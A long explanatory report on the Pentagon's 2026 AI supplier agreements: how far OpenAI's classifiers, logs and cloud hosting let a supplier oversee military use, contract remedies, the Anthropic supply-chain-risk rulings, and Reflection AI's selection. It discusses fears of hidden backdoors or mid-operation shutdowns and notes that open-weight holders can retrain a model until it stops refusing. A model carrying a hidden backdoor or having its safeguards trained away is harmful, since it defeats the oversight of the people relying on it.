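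OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" requires. People could not review every request on a system as busy as GenAI.mil, so they would more likely examine a sample or the requests that a classifier flags.

A security clearance might not let them see even those. The government divides its most sensitive work into compartments, and a cleared engineer needs separate approval to enter each one. The Pentagon could put the phone search in a compartment that no OpenAI employee could enter. OpenAI's published clauses include no right to see logs, though the redacted "System Oversight" section that Biddle found in the February 27 amendment might include one.

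"Cloud-only" also does not specify whose cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. If the model runs in a data center that the Pentagon or its contractor controls, OpenAI may need their cooperation to read a log or install a new classifier, which would make its verification less independent than it sounds.

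OpenAI also argues that its contract covers only the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, meaning a computer in the field such as one aboard a drone. The restriction makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and a distant server. But it doesn't rule out every use of the model in such weapons. A drone with a working link could receive instructions from a model in the cloud, and software that picks targets before a mission doesn't have to be on the drone.

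### What if a control blocks a lawful request?

If OpenAI's classifier blocked an analyst from searching purchased location data, the Pentagon could complain that it had paid for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could answer that it had kept full discretion over its safeguards. Tillipman calls this conflict unresolved. OpenAI's March amendment restricts the use of purchased data, so it might settle this case in OpenAI's favor, but the same conflict could arise over any lawful request the amendment does not cover.

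Much could depend on how the contract defines "the AI System" that the Pentagon may use. If the system includes the safety stack, the Pentagon agreed to use a product that sometimes refuses requests, so a refusal is not a breach. If the term means only the model, the Pentagon has a better argument that OpenAI must not interfere. OpenAI's statement about "full discretion" appears in its explanation of the deal, not in the clauses it quoted.

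Hegseth's January memo supports the Pentagon's side, because he wanted models without usage policies that limit lawful military work. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has drafted a similar, explicit rule for civilian agencies. The clause would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", so a supplier's safety stack could put the company in breach of contract.

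Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He did not describe the safety stack as something the Pentagon had to accept. OpenAI has some leverage while its models are the best available for a task, but the Pentagon signed up eight suppliers partly so that it could switch.

### Open-weight models and cloud computing

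Reflection AI has the least control after delivery. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon or a contractor copies the parameters onto its own servers, so the analyst's request never has to reach the developer. The Pentagon decides whether to keep logs or install filters. The model may still refuse the phone search, but whoever holds the parameters can train it further until it complies. Reflection could put limits in its license, but it would have no technical way to check whether the Pentagon obeyed them.

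This suits the Pentagon's wish for independence, because a developer can't withdraw a model that is already on the customer's servers, or replace it without the customer's help. The Pentagon also takes on more of the work of finding flaws and maintaining safeguards. Reflection might help under a support contract, but its staff would see only what the Pentagon chose to show them.

NVIDIA would be in the same position if its agreement covers its open models. As a chipmaker, it knows even less about how its products are used, because a processor runs whatever software the buyer loads and ordinarily sends the manufacturer no information about the purpose. Biddle cites a New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on NVIDIA chips. This does not show that NVIDIA knew about the drones' missions or could have stopped them.

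If the analyst's model runs on a cloud owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, that company can usually see technical records, such as which account connected and how much computing it used. Encryption and access rules may keep its staff from seeing the contents of the request. The company could physically cut off the service to block one search, but that might also stop logistics, maintenance and intelligence work that nobody objects to.

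Cloud companies also sell managed access to other developers' models. The cloud company may then run the filters and hold the logs, and the developer may see little or nothing of either. So Warren's question about which products each company supplies comes before her questions about control. Microsoft might answer the control questions differently for rented servers than for a managed model, even if both were in the same data center.

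### When a model arrives through Palantir

An integrator is a contractor that combines models, databases and other software into one product. Palantir does this with the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and intelligence platform, which has used Claude. An officer who uses Maven does not necessarily type a question to Claude, because Palantir's software can gather the data, write the request, send it to the model and display the answer on a map.

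The model may therefore receive only a fragment of the task. A request to rank 40 buildings by their distance from a radar site doesn't show whether the officer is planning an evacuation or an airstrike. Even a developer that could see every prompt might misjudge the use, and so might a filter that checks each request separately. The integrator would know more about the purpose.

Using an integrator also affects whom the supplier has legal rights against. According to the court record, the Pentagon's platform partners, rather than the Pentagon, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic might have a claim against Palantir but none against the Pentagon.

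The raid on Venezuela showed how little Anthropic could see of Claude's military use. Scientific American cited a Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic asked Palantir about it afterwards. The question alarmed Michael, but it is also evidence that Anthropic lacked the control he feared, because a company with access to the logs would have had less need to ask.

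In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said he also did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the February 28 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the military had followed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is largely right, because although Amodei might have known that Maven's normal procedure required a person's approval, he could not have known from Anthropic's own records whether anyone followed it that day or how carefully they checked the target.

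### What a contract allows after a breach

If OpenAI did find out about the phone search and believed it broke the March amendment, its legal options would depend on the type of contract. OpenAI has not said which type its classified deal is. The papers Biddle obtained suggest the deal is a modification of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, in which case it is probably an other transaction agreement.

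With a standard federal contract, OpenAI could bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It would first submit the claim to the contracting officer, the government official responsible for the contract. If it disagreed with the officer's decision, it could appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The remedy is usually money, which helps a company the government has underpaid, but OpenAI might not have lost any money because of the phone search.

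OpenAI would also generally have to keep working during a dispute. The act lets agencies require this of contractors, and the standard disputes clause requires them to "proceed diligently with performance". Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article on military AI contracts, that commercial contracts seldom do the same. The rule protects the military from losing a weapon or service over an unpaid bill, but it could also require OpenAI to keep supplying the model while a board decided whether the Pentagon was misusing it.

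The act gives these rights only to the company that holds the government contract. A developer that sells through an integrator usually cannot bring its own claim and has to persuade the main contractor to bring one for it. Palantir might not want to sue its largest customers over a limit that Anthropic wrote. The people whose phones the analyst searched have no rights under the act.

The act doesn't cover other transaction agreements, so the parties can copy its procedures, write their own or say almost nothing about disputes. OpenAI could in theory have negotiated a right to suspend one user or one project while an independent expert investigated, which would come close to what Warren asked about. It could also have received less protection than a standard contract provides. OpenAI's published clauses include no dispute procedure.

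OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. Tillipman objects that termination withdraws the technology entirely and comes after the misuse. By then the analyst would already have the names. Ending the contract might prevent another search, but only if OpenAI learned of the first one and was willing to give up the rest of its classified work.

Termination might not remove the model. OpenAI could stop serving a model from its own computers, but a copy of Claude Gov on a military network would keep running until someone deleted it. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. That threat was never tested because the Pentagon chose to phase Claude out.

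A supplier may find it easier to decline the next contract than to leave the current one. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program to identify objects in drone footage. Google finished the contract and did not seek another. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and points out that stopping work could have damaged the performance record that agencies consult when they award contracts. Google later won other defense work.

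### The fear of a shutdown in mid-operation

The Pentagon resists supplier control mainly because of the danger to troops. In his March 2 memo on Anthropic, Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared hidden biases and backdoors. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

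Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility, no technical control and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's head of public sector work gave the technical details under oath. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the testimony described an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks.

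Michael narrowed his argument in a second declaration on March 24, a week after his first, and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behavior into a new version. The courts have since disagreed about Anthropic's designations as a supply chain risk, but the Pentagon did not contest the evidence that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model.

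The fear about updates is harder to dismiss, because nobody can test a model with every possible prompt and a hidden flaw could survive the Pentagon's checks. But the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version and can keep the old one if it has doubts. Any other supplier's model carries the same risk. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than another company's "black box" and argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic itself.

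Michael's original fear fits OpenAI's description of its system better than it fits Claude Gov. A supplier that runs the safety stack and can update its classifiers can technically block a request during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's approach because the Pentagon would interpret the legal limits, which removed the risk of a shutdown in mid-operation. But a classifier blocks requests according to its settings, however the Pentagon interprets those limits. Either the Pentagon accepted OpenAI having a power that it had called intolerable for Anthropic to have, or the full agreement gives OpenAI less control than the company has described.

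A supplier could also receive risk scores or selected logs after an operation without being able to interrupt it, so the danger of a shutdown does not justify withholding all records from the supplier. The Pentagon would still have a strong reason to protect secrets, and might prefer to give the records to its inspector general or to cleared congressional staff. Claude Gov was already producing risk scores, so the Pentagon could have let someone outside the chain of command examine them without giving Anthropic the power to shut the system down.

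## Can a company refuse the Pentagon's terms?

A supplier can refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. Neither Anthropic nor the government disputed this in court. Anthropic sued over the government's further actions against it. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but in September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems as a security risk.

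Warren suggested in July that the Pentagon was using the May 1 agreements to press Anthropic to give up its limits. The California case produced much of the public evidence on how the Pentagon treats a supplier that refuses its terms, though neither lawsuit was about those agreements.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in two letters, under two separate statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713.

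| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the Pentagon can protect | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the Pentagon can postpone if the need is urgent |
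| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Position in early December 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in California, where it is based, along with Trump's order to all federal agencies. It filed both cases on March 9.

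Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, but instead invoked the "rarely used" section 4713. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) says the designation more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

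### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's February 27 post. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

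Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The government argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been debating, in private and in public, how the government should use a powerful technology. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, so the case depended on why it had taken them.

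The evidence of motive came largely from officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation it was meant to justify.

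The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. It also pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but that the government had acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. Lin responded by citing the government's later argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She reasoned that if this was the real fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

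That inference is weaker than Lin suggested, because Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused. The refusal therefore probably mattered as well as the criticism. But the threat also undermines the Pentagon's case, since signing a contract would not make a company that might sabotage a model trustworthy.

Michael's behavior after the designation was also hard to explain. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government said the continuing talks proved that speech was not the problem. Lin concluded that the Pentagon would probably have made a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic in public.

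Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", even if the Pentagon trusts it less as a result.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees that left this out. The omission is relevant to Warren's complaint about secrecy because Congress wrote the requirement so that it could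 check such decisions.

Hegseth's most sweeping measure was his order that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order and did not defend it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. But she refused the government's request to delay a permanent injunction by a week, noting that it had obeyed the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

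Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thought Lin had underestimated the Pentagon's problem. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but a much weaker one for Trump's order, which also covered agencies with no military role.

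### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. Anthropic asked it to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued, and the court refused in its *Order* (2026) of April 8. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the court decided only who should bear the risk in the meantime, not whether the designation was lawful.

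At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They also suggested that AI's unpredictability, combined with the government's distrust of its supplier, might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the Pentagon or its contractors, was a risk the statute covered (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new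 technology was part of Hegseth's job, and that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution.

Henderson disagreed with the majority over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" it, but this is probably a slip, since that view would have supported the majority.

### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts reviewed different designations, so both judgments can take effect at once. Under section 3252 the danger must come from an adversary, and Lin found it absurd to treat a difficult supplier as one. Section 4713, the statute in the Washington case, helps the Pentagon because it refers to "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. It still had to show a risk of sabotage or similar manipulation, which is harder to find in an open disagreement about contract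 terms.

The difference in wording can't explain the constitutional disagreement. Anthropic brought the same retaliation claim in both courts, over decisions Hegseth made on the same day and for largely the same reasons. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, but the D.C. Circuit majority found no constitutional violation. Lin examined the officials' motives closely, while the majority gave more weight to Hegseth's authority to judge security risks.

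The courts also differed over Anthropic's lack of warning. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a company it had labeled a Chinese military company, notice and a chance to respond. Lin relied on that decision in ruling that Anthropic deserved the same. In the section 4713 case, the Pentagon could invoke the exception for urgent threats. The threat's urgency is debatable, because Hegseth had allowed up to six months to replace Claude.

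On October 13, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the required notice and that the decision conflicted with Lin's.

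Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected one here, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20, and there was no news of a decision by early December.

The California case may not be over either. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again, but it is unclear whether it did. A Ninth Circuit decision against Anthropic would remove the main ruling that protects a supplier in this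 position.

### What refusing has cost

Anthropic's first losses came within hours of Trump's February 27 post, at agencies that had not been part of the dispute over military use. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government-wide AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

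More than 100 businesses also contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

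Those were forecasts by a company seeking a court's protection, and the worst of them did not come true. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force by then. The growth shows that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's business, but not that it could have survived a ban on dealing with any military contractor.

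Anthropic did lose the military work. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by the start of September. The order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's injunction did not stop the Pentagon from changing suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit had left the other designation in force.

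In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude. Vincent reported that month that the Pentagon expected to finish the move by October, so it apparently missed its deadline by a few weeks. Michael did not publish the data behind his figure, which could refer to users, tasks or computing. Even so, it suggests that the Pentagon needed little more than half a year to replace a supplier it had depended on, so being hard to replace may give a company leverage only for a short time.

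Contractors may stop using Claude even where the law doesn't require it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of their military work, but they can still use it for other customers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor whose engineers use the same software for every customer may find it easier to stop than to prove that Claude was never used on a Pentagon project. If many do, Anthropic will lose some of the business that Hegseth had no power to cut off.

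Meanwhile, parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company offered Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, to selected organizations for defensive work. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Anthropic's chief executive discussed further collaboration at the White House that month. The government submitted no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

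### Did the pressure reach other suppliers?

Lin's ruling supports the broader suspicion behind Warren's claim. Lin wrote that the government had set out to make a "public example" of Anthropic, and that the audience was presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors". She based this on the public and unusually harsh way Trump and Hegseth acted, and cited no internal message in which an official stated such a plan.

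In the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), TechNet and three other technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that the government had effectively debarred Anthropic without the required process. In the California case, trade groups said their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers were selling AI to the Pentagon.

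It is much harder to show that fear changed what the May 1 companies signed. xAI had agreed to classified use before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and he told Anthropic at that meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, some of them did not need a threat to agree. OpenAI even obtained additional language on surveillance after the designation, which suggests that a supplier could still bargain once it had accepted the "lawful use" standard.

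Google is a more plausible case because it agreed to its terms in late April, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. But it also had commercial reasons to want the work. Comparing its drafts from before and after February 27 would provide better evidence than the timing does, and Warren asked Hegseth for that kind of negotiating history.

The designation was a much stronger way to pressure Anthropic than the May 1 agreements, which mainly gave the Pentagon alternatives that any customer may seek. Warren's claim would be stronger if she had aimed it at the designation and Trump's order, since a court has since found unlawful retaliation in them.

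### What a supplier can still insist on

A supplier can ask for any limits it wants before signing. If the Pentagon refuses, the supplier can decline the contract, and under Lin's ruling it can explain its reasons publicly without facing a government-wide ban. That protection currently rests on one district judge's decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for future disputes because every supplier the Pentagon excludes under section 4713 has to challenge the decision in that court. A defense secretary who wanted to exclude another supplier would therefore have good reason to use section 4713 rather than section 3252. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the supplier would face a precedent that defers heavily to the Pentagon's judgment of risk. Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that this exposes US companies to punishment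 for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Refusing the Pentagon's terms is riskiest for a supplier whose product is already in military systems. The Pentagon can decline to buy from a newcomer, but it may see an existing supplier that objects to its terms as a danger to work in progress. Companies therefore have a reason to set their limits before the first deployment. However, Anthropic had done so through its usage policy, and the Pentagon later demanded that it drop those limits.

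The rulings also do not settle what happens to a supplier that enforces limits the Pentagon has accepted. If OpenAI's classifier blocked a search of purchased location data, the Pentagon could go beyond a contract dispute and argue that OpenAI is a supply chain risk because it can interrupt military work. OpenAI could reply that using a safeguard the Pentagon had agreed to is neither sabotage nor manipulation. That argument seems right, but no court has considered it, and the D.C. Circuit's deference makes the outcome uncertain.

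No court has decided whether the Pentagon could force a company to supply AI without the company's limits on its use. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to do so, but never tried. The government has traditionally used the act to put its orders ahead of other customers' and to expand the production of scarce goods. Making a company retrain a model to do something it considers unsafe would be a much more aggressive use, and would probably raise its own First Amendment challenge.

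## How were the companies chosen?

The Pentagon has explained why it wanted several AI suppliers, but not how it picked these eight. Warren asked Hegseth for his selection criteria, the names of any companies whose talks had failed, and any plans to add more. No answers are public. Her most pointed questions concerned Reflection AI, which had not released a model when the Pentagon announced its agreement. The company's investors include a fund linked to Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son.

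### What the Pentagon has said

In its May 1 release, the Department of War counted all eight companies among the world's "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". It gave no selection criteria or contract values and did not say whether any other companies had competed. It came closest to stating a criterion when it said that American leadership depends on domestic developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for the Pentagon's missions. Suppliers apparently had to be American, be capable, and accept the Pentagon's terms on use, and Anthropic met all but the last of these conditions.

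Most of the choices are easy to explain. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had prototype contracts from 2025 and had all agreed to classified use before May. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run large clouds, which TechSpot pointed out let the Pentagon use existing secure systems instead of building new ones. TechSpot also reported that NVIDIA's agreement centers on Nemotron, its family of open models, and saw the inclusion of NVIDIA and Reflection as a push toward such models.

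It is less clear why other companies are missing. In April, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders were suddenly calling small military AI startups, such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. Neither was on the May 1 list. Meta was also absent, although it already offered its open Llama models to federal agencies, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon may have failed to reach terms with these companies or never asked them. An answer to Warren's question about failed talks would have helped settle that.

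Choosing suppliers without an open contest is not necessarily improper. If the May 1 agreements are other transaction agreements, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2025, the standard procurement rules on competition do not apply, and the Pentagon can move faster. But outsiders have no published scoring to explain why one company was chosen and another was not.

### Who is behind Reflection?

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in March 2024, according to Open Source For You's *Nvidia Backs Reflection AI With $800M In Pursuit Of Open-Weight AI*. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, including $800 million from NVIDIA. Other backers include the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and 1789 Capital, the fund where Trump Jr. is a partner. FutureSearch,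 a forecasting company, says Reflection raised more money in March 2026 at a valuation of $25 billion, but Open Source For You says a figure of $20 billion to $25 billion was still under discussion in mid-2026.

Investors were paying for a model that Reflection had not yet released. Its earlier product, Asimov, was an AI agent that ran on other companies' models, according to FutureSearch. Axios noted that Reflection still had no public frontier model three weeks after the Pentagon's announcement.

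Warren was right about the facts, but the Pentagon might have tested an unreleased model, or signed up Reflection early so that it could use a later one quickly. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance had taken 18 months, so the Pentagon had a practical reason to start before Reflection's model was ready. Neither the Pentagon nor Reflection has publicly given either explanation.

The Energy Department also agreed that month to use Reflection's models, customized with the department's data, for research across its 17 national laboratories. The agreement shows that the Pentagon was not alone in trusting the company, but it is weak evidence of the technology's quality. It also does little to rule out political influence, because both departments answer to the same president.

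Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5 and published its parameters on October 16, five and a half months after the Pentagon's announcement. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Beam has about 500 billion parameters and comes close to models four times its size on some benchmarks. FutureSearch reported that it ranked tenth among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is a respectable start, but it makes the Pentagon's description of Reflection in May as a "leading frontier" company look generous.

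The ranking may understate Beam's value to the Pentagon, which is unlikely to put a Chinese model on its classified networks. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, wrote that Reflection meant Beam to compete with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, saw Beam as an option for Western governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models.

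The Pentagon has not said what Reflection will supply, but it will most likely be Beam or a military version of it. Reflection also released code for training Beam further and tools to measure how customization changes its abilities and safety guardrails. The Pentagon could use these to train the model on classified data without showing the data to Reflection, and to check whether the training had weakened the model's refusals.

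### Does Reflection reduce the Pentagon's dependence?

An open-weight model addresses Michael's fear of a shutdown more directly than another hosted model would, because the developer cannot withdraw it. Reflection's chief executive made the same argument to Constantin: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open." A new American developer of open models also gives the Pentagon another choice if NVIDIA's open models fall short.

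However, Reflection is not very independent of the other suppliers. NVIDIA is its largest known investor. Reflection also rents computing power from SpaceX under a lease that runs from July 2026 through 2029 and costs $150 million a month after an initial ramp-up, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). At the full rate, the lease would total about $6.3 billion. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, FutureSearch says. If SpaceX ended it, any copy of Beam on the Pentagon's servers would keep working, but Reflection might struggle to train a successor.

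Wanting several suppliers is a good reason to include developers of open models, but it does not explain why the Pentagon chose one that had released nothing when others had already published models it could test.

### The link to Donald Trump Jr.

1789 Capital made Trump Jr. a partner in November 2024, days after his father won the election. Bloomberg Law's *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the firm invested $100 million in Reflection. Both 1789 and NVIDIA declined to comment. The funding round stood at $1 billion when the report appeared in September 2025 and later doubled, so 1789's final investment may have been different.

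At Reflection's October valuation, $100 million would have bought a little over 1 percent of the company. If investors valued it at $25 billion in March 2026, that stake would have roughly tripled on paper before the Pentagon announced anything. The agreement therefore cannot have caused most of that gain unless investors already expected it. The agreement's value to Reflection is unknown because the Pentagon published no price. A defense contract can also help a young company win other customers, as Stone noted.

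Trump Jr. shares in 1789's profits but does not sit on its investment committee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), which carried a Washington Post report. The financial link is therefore well supported, though the only source for its size is anonymous. There is no direct public evidence that the link influenced the Pentagon's choice, and no one has reported that Trump Jr. or anyone else from 1789 discussed Reflection with Pentagon officials. The same article said no evidence had surfaced that Trump Jr. or his brother Eric had improperly used political connections for their companies.

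Trump Jr., the Pentagon and the White House have issued general denials. Trump Jr.'s spokesman said he does not "interface with the Federal Government" for companies he invests in or advises. The Pentagon said, "No company receives preferential treatment", and the White House said there were no conflicts of interest. None of these statements mentions Reflection, which does not appear to have commented publicly on the question.

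Warren asked whether Pentagon officials had discussed the award with Trump Jr. or his representatives, but influence could also come through other people, such as White House officials. Vulcan Elements, a rare-earth magnet startup backed by 1789, received a $620 million Pentagon loan. In an August letter to 1789, Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, cited a ProPublica report that White House adviser Peter Navarro had initiated the loan request. If a White House official had similarly recommended Reflection, Hegseth could truthfully say that nobody at the Pentagon had spoken to Trump Jr.

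An official might also favor a company without any contact, just because they know who its investors are. That would be very hard to prove or rule out. Records of the Pentagon's criteria, when it wrote them and how it scored Reflection against other developers would be better evidence than a list of conversations. Warren's request for the criteria may therefore be more useful than her question about Trump Jr.

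Raskin described 1789's growth from about $150 million in assets to more than $3 billion as evidence of corruption. The firm's lawyers replied in September that the letter contained factual errors and that 1789's investment strategy predated the election, according to Axios' *1789 Capital fires back at Congressional inquiry* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that in late November Raskin demanded records from four companies 1789 had invested in, but not from Reflection. Trump Jr. said of the corruption concerns, "I can see what they are saying. It doesn’t make it so."

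### The earlier dispute over xAI

Warren had already questioned the Pentagon's choice of an AI supplier on September 10, 2025, when she wrote to Hegseth about xAI's prototype contract, worth up to $200 million. According to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official had said the contract "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months.

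Warren suspected improper influence because Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had recently worked in the Trump administration as a special government employee with access to sensitive contracting data. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time. She also objected to Grok, xAI's chatbot, because it had recently produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

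A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department answers members of Congress directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. No contracting records for any of the four prototype awards were online at the time.

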